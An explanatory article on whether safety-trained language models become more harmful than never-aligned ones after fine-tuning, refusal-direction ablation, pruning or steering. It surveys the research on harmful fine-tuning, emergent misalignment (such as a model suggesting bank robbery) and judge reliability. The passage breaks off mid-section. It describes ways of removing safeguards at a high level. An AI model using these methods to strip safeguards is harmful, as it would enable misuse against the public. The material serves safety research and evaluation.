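# Why aligned models sometimes end up worse than never-aligned ones after perturbation

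## What does it mean for an aligned model to end up worse than a never-aligned one?

Alignment training makes a language model helpful, honest and unwilling to cause harm. It comes late in training, once the model can already write fluently, and later changes can weaken it. For example, a company may train the model further on its own documents, a researcher may delete some of its internal parts, or someone who has downloaded it may try to strip its safeguards. Such a change might only undo the alignment training, but it could also leave the model more harmful than one that never had it. Testing for this takes some care because "worse than a never-aligned model" can mean two things, and a model can be worse in one sense but not the other.

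### The stages of training

A language model takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), a paper on how to evaluate such models, divides the usual training into two stages. In the first, pre-training, developers adjust the model to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next, across a huge body of web pages, textbooks, academic papers and code. A model with only this training is called a *base model*.

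A base model continues text. If the text is a question, the continuation may well be an answer, but the model's training doesn't favour a correct answer over a likely one. Chan and colleagues give the example of textbooks, which print common mistakes to explain them. A base model that has learned this pattern may answer a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. Similarly, a base model that responds to a harmful request with rambling or another question has not refused the request.

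Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, on pairs of an instruction and a good response. The model still learns to predict tokens, but the training loss covers only the response tokens, and special markers separate the user's words from the reply. In the notation of *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how post-training shapes a model's values, training raises log π_θ(y | x), the log-probability that a model with weights θ gives to response y after instruction x. Next comes preference training, where each example has an instruction and two responses, one preferred and one rejected by human judges or a model standing in for them. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *WildTrace* (2026) also includes reinforcement learning in current recipes. In this step,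 the model writes its own responses, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

Developers can do safety training without a separate stage by including harmful requests paired with refusals among the other training examples. Leaving those examples out produces a *helpful-only model*, which follows instructions but has not learned to refuse harmful ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o by filtering safety-relevant requests and refusals out of the post-training data, then training the model to answer every query.

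The *never-aligned model* is the one that lacks the restriction under study, usually a base model or a helpful-only model. For *concept erasure*, which changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen person, object or style, it is the model before erasure. "Never-aligned" is a matter of degree, because base models and helpful-only models can still show some safety behavior. Developers can put safety into pre-training itself. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a standard base model completed 44% of unsafe prompts harmfully, compared with 11% for a base model with safety-oriented pre-training. Wang and colleagues note that their helpful-only version of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, still refused in some domains.

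### Refusal

Refusal is the most visible result of safety training. When asked for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin, Meta's Llama 3 8B replies that it cannot create such content and offers to help with something else. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and scores every reply in two ways. One score checks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and the other uses a second model to judge whether the reply contains anything harmful.

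The two scores are needed because a count of refusals alone can make a model look more or less safe than it is. A reply can lack the stock refusal phrases and still be useless to someone who wants to do harm, so *harmful compliance* means a usable answer to a harmful request, not just the absence of a refusal. Models also refuse for reasons that have little to do with harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) includes refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of requests that are too vague.

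### Weights, activations and directions

A model's *weights* are numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. They stay fixed while the model is in use. They contain everything the model has learned, including grammar and when to refuse a request, but not as a list of rules that anyone could look up.

*Activations* are the numbers that the model computes from its weights for one particular input, and they change with every input. At each token, every layer of the model reads a long list of numbers and adds its own contribution. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write this running list, the residual stream, as a sum. After three layers it is

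h₃ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + (Attn₃ + MLP₃)

where h₀ represents the input, each Attn term is what a layer adds after drawing in information from other tokens, and each MLP term is what it adds by transforming the information at the token itself. Since everything accumulates in one list, a researcher can alter the list midway, and all later layers will then work with the altered version.

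A list of 4,000 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the list. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions. The further the activations lie along one, the more strongly the concept is present, and pushing them along it changes the output to match. The projection φᵀh measures how far they lie along it, and is calculated by multiplying the pattern φ and the activations h entry by entry and adding up the results. The *refusal direction* separates requests that a model refuses from those it answers. Arditi and colleagues found one in each of 13 chat models, and pushing activations along it made one model refuse even to list the health benefits of yoga. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they caution that a direction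 that controls refusal need not be the only way a model represents it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* supports this caution, reporting that different categories of refusal had distinct directions, although the directions for safety and content policy lay closer to one another than to the rest.

### Kinds of perturbation

A *perturbation* here is any later change that can weaken a restriction trained into a model. The most common is fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the finished model's weights to fit new examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that a few malicious examples removed the safety training of Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, and that benign data also degraded it. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can also produce *emergent misalignment*, which is broad misbehaviour on unrelated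 questions.

Ablation removes one part of the model's computation and leaves the rest alone. The part may be a component of the network or, in refusal ablation, the refusal direction. Pruning sets selected weights to zero. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that matter to safety but not to general usefulness. These made up about 3% of all weights, and removing them compromised safety with little loss of usefulness.

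Activation editing, or steering, adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward traits with no explicit tie to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness, and measured how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. Steering typically changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points, raising it for some traits and lowering it for others. When the researchers added attack prompts, steering toward certain traits often raised the rate by more than 30 points. In tests with one kind of attack prompt, five of the six models showed a strong relation: the more a trait's direction pointed against the refusal direction, the more unsafe answers steering produced. The smallest model showed no such relation.

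Fine-tuning trains the model on new examples, so harmful output afterwards may come from those examples. Ablation and pruning add no new material, so any harmful ability that appears after them was already in the model.

### Four measurements

To find out whether a perturbed model is worse than a never-aligned one, a researcher needs to compare harm rates, where a harm rate is the share of test questions that draw a harmful response. The full comparison takes four rates: the never-aligned model's before and after the perturbation (N₀ and N₁), and the aligned model's before and after the same perturbation (A₀ and A₁). If alignment training works at all, A₀ is lower than N₀. The perturbation then moves A₀ to A₁, and whether the aligned model counts as worse depends on which rate A₁ is compared with.

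- *Reversion*: A₁ is about equal to N₀. The perturbed aligned model returns to the level of the unperturbed never-aligned model and stops there.
- *Overshoot*: A₁ is greater than N₀. The perturbed aligned model is more harmful than the unperturbed never-aligned model.
- *Matched overshoot*: A₁ is greater than N₁. The perturbed aligned model is more harmful than a never-aligned model given the same perturbation.

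These three labels are introduced by this reference, and the studies discussed here do not use them. A₁ may also stay below N₀, which means some of the protection remains.

An invented example shows how the readings come apart.

| Harm rate | Before | After the same perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Never-aligned model | 20% | 45% |
| Aligned model | 2% | 35% |

This is overshoot, since 35% is well above the never-aligned model's original 20%. It is not matched overshoot, because the same perturbation took the never-aligned model to 45%, ten points higher than the aligned one. The aligned model's rate rose more, by 33 points compared with 25, but it started lower and still ended lower. Anyone who looked only at the rises would wrongly conclude that alignment training had backfired.

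Suppose the perturbation takes the never-aligned model to 30% instead of 45%, and the other three numbers stay the same. Both conditions now hold, because 35% exceeds both 20% and 30%. But the aligned model gives the same answers as it did in the 45% case and is exactly as dangerous.

Overshoot is relevant to the risk of releasing a model. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider what other people may turn it into, and N₀ is a sensible baseline because it is the harm to expect from a model that never had safeguards. The reason A₁ is high doesn't matter to the people harmed. To find out whether alignment training contributed to the harm, we need matched overshoot. If two models differ only in their alignment training and go through the same perturbation, a higher harm rate in the aligned one must be due to that training or to how the perturbation acts on it.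 Without N₁ this inference fails, since fine-tuning on harmful examples might make any model harmful. The causal effect can also appear without overshoot. If a perturbation lowers the never-aligned model's rate from 20% to 10% and leaves the aligned model at 15%, the aligned model is more harmful than its matched partner but less harmful than the never-aligned model was before the perturbation.

Experiments do not always fill all four cells. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared a base model from the Qwen2.5 family, its instruction-tuned version, and that version after fine-tuning on insecure code. The base model and the insecure-code model assigned similarly high probabilities to a reply expressing a wish to kill dangerous humans, while the instruction-tuned model assigned it a much lower one. Giordani concludes that the fine-tuning eroded alignment and let base-model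 behaviour return. In the terms above, this is a claim of reversion, based on probabilities rather than a harm rate. The comparison has no N₁ because it does not include a base model fine-tuned on the same code.

Using an aligned model with its refusals removed as the never-aligned model would be circular here, because it assumes that removing refusals returns a model to its never-aligned state. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of the downsides of safety training in different languages, uses such models as a stand-in for helpful-only models, which developers withhold from the public. That choice is defensible for the study's purpose.

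*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides real data for all four cells. It put 21 openly available models through nine kinds of tampering and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they were. It excluded any tampering that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. After malicious tampering, the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84, so there was no matched overshoot. Among Llama 3 models, the post-trained versions typically scored higher than the base versions, most noticeably at the smallest size and only slightly in the larger ones. Refusal rates in the two versions were similar, however, and the difference seems to come from the better quality of the post-trained models' harmful answers. That fits the definition of matched overshoot, but it looks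 more like a gain in skill than damage to a safeguard.

In the same benchmark, Mistral-7B-Instruct overshoots numerically, but the result means little. Its worst-case score after tampering was 0.90, far above the untouched base model's 0.31, but it had already scored 0.64 before tampering. Hossain and colleagues attribute the base model's low score to poor instruction-following, since it answered requests badly in general, including harmful ones. The worst-case scores of all undefended models of this size, including base models, fell between 0.86 and 0.90, so any matched overshoot is at most 0.04.

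### Two kinds of harm

So far, "harmful" has meant answering harmful requests, where the harmful intent comes from the user. A model can also make malicious suggestions when the user has asked for nothing wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a person who needs money quickly asks a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice for help, and the model first suggests robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly distinguishes attacks on refusal, which usually target on-topic harmful requests, from the study of emergent misalignment, which concerns benign questions outside the training domain.

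Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws a related distinction between *misuse*, in which a user instructs the system to cause harm, and *misalignment*, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. These categories fit only loosely here, because a model that recommends bank robbery after training on bad car advice may not know that it is causing such harm.

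The two harms can occur separately, since a model may answer nearly anything and still treat ordinary users decently. The helpful-only GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues tested was trained to answer every query, so complying with harmful requests was close to its purpose. Its 7% score on 44 questions designed to bring out malice came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and it showed no general ill will.

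In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found evidence that misbehaviour can rise while refusal barely changes. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tracked eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on questions outside each dataset's subject. They measured each shift as a fraction of the largest possible worsening. If a model deceived in 20% of replies before fine-tuning and 60% after, its deception rose by 40 points out of a possible 80, a shift of 0.5. The worst-affected model, Ministral-3-14B, shifted by 0.565 on average, while its refusal rate fell by only about 6 points. Some of that shift may reflect lost ability, since the model's scores on capability tests also fell by nearly 7 points. The questions also don't cleanly separate misbehaviour from loss of refusal,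 because refusing counts as the good outcome for four of the eight behaviours, including dangerous content.

All four measurements must therefore concern the same kind of harm. An aligned model that has lost its refusals could overshoot on harmful compliance without showing any malice, and a model fine-tuned on bad advice could do the reverse. Experiments that remove refusal mostly measure harmful compliance, and experiments on emergent misalignment mostly measure malice, so a result from one is weak evidence about the other.

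## Which comparison is fair, and what can fake the effect?

Overshoot is the difference between two measured rates, A₁ for the perturbed model and N₀ for the never-aligned one. Anything that lowers N₀ or raises A₁ can therefore produce it, even if the perturbed model is no more dangerous than the never-aligned one. Most experiments measure N₀ on a base model, which can score low because it refuses some harmful requests and answers others badly. A₁ can be too high because a judge misreads the perturbed model's answers, or because one training run happened to turn out worse than another.

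### Base models refuse too

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and counted the replies that opened with a stock refusal such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless instructions, so the base models were responding to the harm rather than declining at random.

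Later work found lower rates in some models and similar rates in others. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful requests, and also found that it refused 1% of harmless requests.

| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Source |
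|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | 48% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | Du and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | Yu and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B | 13% | comment under Kissane and colleagues' post |

These rates depend heavily on the test and the prompt. On a different set of questions, one of two closely related models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, refused more than twice as often as the other. Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100% when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, although the post calls many of the added refusals "incompetent" because the model claimed not to understand or not to be able to help. Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figures for this reason. A researcher could also create or remove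 an overshoot just by changing the base model's prompt.

LLaMA 1 7B was trained only to predict text, yet it refused about half the requests, usually in short, blunt statements. Its web data predates ChatGPT, so leaked ChatGPT refusals can't be the main explanation. Readers of the post pointed to another possibility for newer models. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pre-training data, and Qwen2's developers added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. These "base" models have therefore already had some of the treatment that a never-aligned model is supposed to lack.

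The refusal direction is also present before alignment training. Arditi and colleagues found that a base model's activations line up with its chat version's refusal direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues showed that the direction affects behaviour. Adding it made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests. Removing it eliminated nearly all refusals in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 but did not work in LLaMA 1.

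Du and colleagues got a more mixed result with Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the base model's refusal direction made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests, but removing that direction only lowered its refusals of harmful ones from 21% to 17%. Removing the instruction-tuned model's own direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction from it left them at 95%. Alignment training seems to have created a largely new direction in this model. This complicates any matched comparison, because "the same perturbation" could mean removing one shared direction from both models or removing each model's own.

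N₁ can rise far above N₀. Yu and colleagues searched each base model for a small group of neurons, under 1% of those examined, that carries refusal. Switching these neurons off almost eliminated refusals and raised harmful compliance on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 48% to 91% in Llama-3-8B, from 33% to 89% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 42% to 88% in Mistral-7B. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it much less. The search favoured groups whose removal made the rest of the model comply, so part of the jump reflects how hard the researchers looked. Even so, if an aligned Llama-3-8B reached 70% after a comparable ablation, its compliance would be 22 points above that of its untouched base (N₀) but 21 points below that of the ablated base (N₁).

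A baseline can also be too high to leave much room for overshoot. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how often models gave harmful answers to 330 instructions. The rate was 68.6% for the Llama-2-7B base model and 85.4% for the Gemma-7B base model, compared with 0% and 2.1% for the aligned versions. On that test, no perturbation could make an aligned Gemma-7B exceed its base model's rate by more than 15 points.

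### Willing or able?

A base model can look harmless simply because it is bad at answering, as Mistral's did in Hossain and colleagues' benchmark. The same may be true of the Mistral base model that Yu and colleagues tested, which refused only 16% of the BeaverTails questions but complied with only 42% of the HarmBench requests. The two percentages can't be added because they come from different question sets, but some of the remaining replies were probably neither refusals nor useful to the person asking.

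Base models probably don't lack the knowledge needed for harmful answers. Du and colleagues mapped where Llama-3.1-8B stores facts by swapping activations between true and false statements, and the maps for the base and instruction-tuned versions correlated at 0.98 or higher. They tested ordinary facts, such as ones about cities and translations. If dangerous facts are also stored similarly in both versions, a base model may have the information for a harmful answer but fail to give it because it hasn't learned to answer questions reliably.

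Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, propose a measure that keeps knowledge and willingness apart before combining them:

effective dangerous capability = knowledge accuracy × compliance rate

The *safety gap* is this product after someone removes the safeguards, minus the product before. Knowledge accuracy comes from a multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most of its questions are harmless, and whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer, so refusing can't lower the score. The compliance rate comes from open-ended dangerous questions, and an automatic judge decides whether the model helped.

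The table gives the biology results for Llama 3 models, all of them instruction-tuned. The products are calculated here from the paper's rounded figures.

| Model size | Accuracy, original | Compliance, original | Product, original | Product after harmful fine-tuning | Product after refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
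| 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70B (Llama 3.3) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.68 | not available |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. For harmful fine-tuning, it goes from 0.32 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, with a dip at 70B, where the original model already complied with 18% of the questions. The underlying score multiplies compliance by knowledge. After refusal ablation, the 8B and 70B models complied almost equally often (0.98 and 0.99), so nearly all of the rise in the combined score from 0.73 to 0.81 comes from the larger model's greater knowledge. A researcher who saw only the combined score might conclude that losing its safeguards had damaged the larger model more.

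The safety gap compares A₁ with A₀, not with a never-aligned model, so even a very large gap is not overshoot. But applying the same two-part score to a never-aligned model as well would show whether an overshooting model had become more willing to do harm or was just better at answering.

The measure has its own limitations. After harmful fine-tuning, the 8B model's multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 0.73, but the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 0.93 to 0.70. Refusal ablation left quality almost unchanged, at 0.92. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that the product overstates the danger if a model handles dangerous questions less well than the harmless ones used to test its knowledge. In a weak model, the damage from harmful fine-tuning can also outweigh any increase in willingness. Qwen2.5-0.5B complied with 74% of the biology questions before harmful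 fine-tuning and 51% after it.

### Judges, benchmarks and incoherent answers

Most harm rates come from a second model acting as judge. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested how much the results depend on that judge. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on five harmless datasets, varying the training settings, and asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmarks. They scored the answers with two judges, Llama Guard 3, which labelled each answer as harmful or not, and the SORRY-Bench benchmark's own evaluator, which labelled whether the model had complied.

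Some of the largest apparent losses of safety came from models that had stopped making sense. Training on ARC, a set of school science questions with one-letter answers, taught the Qwen models to reply with a single letter, even to dangerous questions. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these letters unsafe. The harm rate rose from 6.8% before training to 35.8% for the most accurate ARC-trained version of Qwen-3-8B, and from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen-3-4B. Much of that increase is probably spurious, because a single letter gives no help with anything dangerous.

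Even when answers were coherent, the two judges often disagreed about the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, after it was trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Its harm rate fell during training while its compliance rate rose. The choice of questions could also reverse the result. With the same judge scoring both sets, Llama-3.1-8B trained on school maths problems ended up safer than the starting model on the SORRY-Bench questions but less safe on a set drawn from BeaverTails.

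The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the measured harm rate. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had one judge model apply them to the same answers from six models. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changes of phrasing alone, with the structure of the instructions held fixed, moved it by up to 20 points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, and the widest swings were on copyright requests. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under every wording, but several in the middle swapped. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows how much the results vary with wording but cannot identify the best wording.

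Large differences should remain if the judge changes, but small ones may not. For instance, the matched overshoot in Hossain and colleagues' benchmark is at most 0.04, which is easily small enough for a judge's wording to matter.

Using the same judge for both models makes the comparison fair only if the judge makes the same mistakes on each model's answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Base models and aligned models write in very different styles. Suppose both give harmful answers to 50% of requests, and the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers written in a tidy assistant style but 34% of those in a base model's looser style. If it never flags a harmless answer, it reports 45% for the aligned model and 33% for the base model, a 12-point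 overshoot even though the two models are equally harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified labels. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance when attacks, harder topics or a different tested model changed the kind of answers they scored. Their errors also inflated the reported success of attacks. A perturbed model may likewise produce answers unlike those a judge was validated on.

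Incoherent answers can hide harm as well as be mistaken for it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent. As the researchers pushed an untouched model harder along a direction linked to misalignment, the misalignment rate rose, then fell when the push became strong enough to destroy the model's fluency. Without the coherence scores, the fall would have looked like recovery.

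### Luck and the wrong control

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the order of examples and other chance details, can produce noticeably different models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on two harmless instruction datasets, repeating every run with five seeds. They tested each of the 150 resulting saved models on SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on the same data for the same time complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Results also varied between repeated tests of a single model, more so for fine-tuned models than for the originals, so A₁ tends to be noisier than A₀. Despite this variation, the main finding held, with harmfulness rising substantially in every combination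 of model and dataset.

Changing the random seed can also reverse a comparison between a base and an aligned model. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) applied one kind of activation perturbation to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On one of its measures, the base model looked worse than the instruction-tuned model with one seed (0.66 against 0.42) and better with another (0.55 against 0.65).

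The perturbation needs its own control. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless statements of preference, including some about art, and applied the usual test for emergent misalignment. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, compared with the 4.0% other researchers had reported after training on deliberately misaligned code. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that harmless data can cause emergent misalignment, but the test may classify a few per cent of answers as misaligned after almost any fine-tuning. Either way, a rate of 5% is weak evidence that malicious examples had an effect that harmless ones would not.

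Fraser and colleagues ran a control that points the other way for refusal. They fine-tuned a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, so it went through the whole training process on data that contained little new to it. Harmfulness rose far less than it did with human-written answers, which suggests that the content or format of those answers caused most of the increase.

### What a convincing test needs

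- The never-aligned model should be a helpful-only model trained from the same base and on otherwise identical data, so that a low score is less likely to reflect clumsy answers. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar baseline, measuring the gains from safety training against helpfulness-only training of the same source model.
- Both models should go through the same perturbation, and both should also go through a harmless version of it. For ablation, researchers should report what happens when they remove a shared direction and when they remove each model's own.
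- A coherence check should cover every answer, with the share of incoherent answers published beside the harm rate. Since any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, it helps to try several. Domingues and colleagues repeated their ranking of models with three cut-offs for coherence and five for misalignment.
- Several judges should score the answers, preferably from different model families, as in the two-judge panel that Domingues and colleagues used. People should label a sample from each model, because only that can reveal a judge that is harsher on one model's style. More than one set of questions is needed too.
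- Each training run should be repeated with several seeds, and each question asked more than once. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which found that models switch between refusing and complying from one sample to the next, recommends at least three answers per question. The number of questions matters as well. With 440 questions and harm rates near 50%, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 7 points either way if the answers are independent, even before any variation between seeds.

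## Does further fine-tuning push a model back to its starting point or past it?

Alignment training may use many thousands of examples, yet a far smaller set of unsafe ones can undo it. Two theories attribute this imbalance to a pull away from the aligned state. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the pull comes from the size of the pre-training data and leads back to the base model. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trace it to the narrow range of answers that a trained model gives, and in their equations it need not stop at the base model's level. Most of the experiments in both papers measure safety rather than harm, so overshoot in them would appear as a score below the never-aligned model's.

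### Training as compression

Ji and colleagues start from the fact that a model which predicts text well can also compress it well. A compression program gives short codes to likely pieces of text and long codes to unlikely ones. If a language model supplies the probabilities, a token with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits at 1/8. The cost of a whole text is

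L(x) = −Σ log₂ p_θ(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Apart from the base of the logarithm, a dataset's compressed length under a model is the loss that pre-training minimises, so it shows how well the model fits the dataset. Researchers can track that fit while the model trains on other data.

The theory involves three datasets: the pre-training data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and the perturbation data D₃. It treats the model as a compressor of all three together, with each dataset weighted by its size. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the normalised compression rates for the pre-training and alignment data, k the ratio |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l the ratio |D₃|/|D₂|, which is small. The elasticity theorem then relates the two rates as the perturbation data grow:

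dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

The symbol Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". If the pre-training dataset is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, a little extra data disturbs the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data.

Ji and colleagues compare a model undergoing further fine-tuning to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so the soft spring stretches much more than the stiff one. Stiffness corresponds to dataset size, and stretch corresponds to the change in the distance between the model's output distribution and the dataset's. Pre-training is the stiff spring because its dataset is much larger, and alignment is the soft one.

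The spring analogy behind the word "elasticity" is no reason to expect a model to overshoot its starting point, though the word may suggest it. A weight on a released spring swings past its resting point because it has momentum, whereas the analogy is to springs held still by a steady force.

The theorem also has limits as an account of fine-tuning. It assumes the model is trained on all three datasets together, whereas in practice the perturbation data come last. It also assumes that every dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences carry much of the probability. Ji and colleagues name this second assumption as the theory's main limitation.

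There are also two versions of the result. In one, the perturbation worsens the model's fit to both the pre-training data and the alignment data, but far more for the alignment data. In the version on Peking University's project page for the paper, the perturbation data resemble part of the pre-training data, and the fit to the pre-training data improves while the fit to the alignment data worsens. Only the second version describes a move back toward pre-training, since the forgetting described in the first could leave the model in a new state.

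### Resistance and rebound

The experiments test two predictions. One, *resistance*, is that a model is harder to move away from its pre-training than back toward it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved copies at several points along the way. They trained earlier copies on answers generated by later ones, and later copies on answers generated by earlier ones. Training toward the earlier copy gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, with gaps from 0.0002 to almost 0.1. The consistency is impressive, but the two directions had different target answers, and the earlier copies' answers may just have been easier to predict.

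*Rebound* is the prediction that matters more here. It concerns what happens when fine-tuning runs against earlier alignment training. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They did this for two tasks:

- Film reviews: the positive and negative examples were favourable and unfavourable reviews from the film site IMDb. Each test gave the model the first few tokens of a review to continue, and a classifier measured the share of continuations with a positive tone.
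- Safe dialogue: the examples were safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails. A separate model scored the safety of each new answer.

Models with more positive training started higher and fell faster when negative training began. The fall then slowed and tended to level off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast early fall to rebound, which happens while the model is still far from its pre-trained distribution, and the later slowdown to resistance, which happens once the model is close to that distribution.

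Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the early fall was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama pre-trained on more data. Both trends fit the theory, although the theorem covers only dataset size. The same pattern appeared when models were trained on negative film reviews first and positive ones second. Rebound can therefore also make a bad habit easy to reverse, so it isn't a tendency toward harm.

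### Does any model fall below the base model?

Ji and colleagues do not report any model settling below the base model's level. Their plots mark the pre-trained model's score with a dashed line, and finisky's blog post *ACL 2025 Best Paper* describes the curves as slowing markedly near that line or staying close to it. This is evidence that further fine-tuning pushes a model back toward its starting point rather than past it.

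The paper describes rebound as the rule that the better a model performs after positive training, the worse it becomes after negative training. If that were literally true, the models' performance curves would cross, and the most heavily aligned model would end up the least safe. The reported results support a weaker claim, that performance falls faster in heavily aligned models.

A model that loses safety faster does not necessarily end up less safe than its base model. Suppose a base model has a safety score of 30, a lightly aligned model 50 and a heavily aligned model 90, and each round of fine-tuning on unsafe data halves the gap between an aligned model's score and the base model's.

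| Doses of unsafe data | Lightly aligned | Heavily aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 35 | 45 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 37.5 |

The heavily aligned model loses 30 points on the first dose of fine-tuning, while the other loses only 10. But the heavily aligned model stays safer throughout, and neither model drops below 30. A simple pull toward the base model produces exactly this pattern. For the heavily aligned model to end up less safe than the other, alignment training would have to do further damage that the pull doesn't account for.

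The rebound experiment also lacks the fourth measurement, N₁. Every model received at least 1,000 positive examples before the negative ones, so the experiment doesn't measure what the negative examples alone do to the base model.

The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) includes an experiment comparing two copies of the Llama2-7B base model, one with safety training on BeaverTails and one without. Both copies then went through the same fine-tuning on a mixture of ordinary and harmful data. The safety-trained copy was slightly more resistant to the harmful data until its share of the mixture became high enough to break that resistance. Even then, the safety-trained copy did not end up worse than the copy without safety training, so the experiment found no overshoot.

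### The rebound force and the driving force

The theory of Huang and colleagues follows a model's behaviour step by step during fine-tuning. It begins with an *alignment score* S, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer to a prompt drawn from some set:

S(θ) = E_x [ Σ π_θ(y | x), summed over all aligned answers y ]

What counts as aligned depends on the study. If it means harmless, S is one minus the harm rate.

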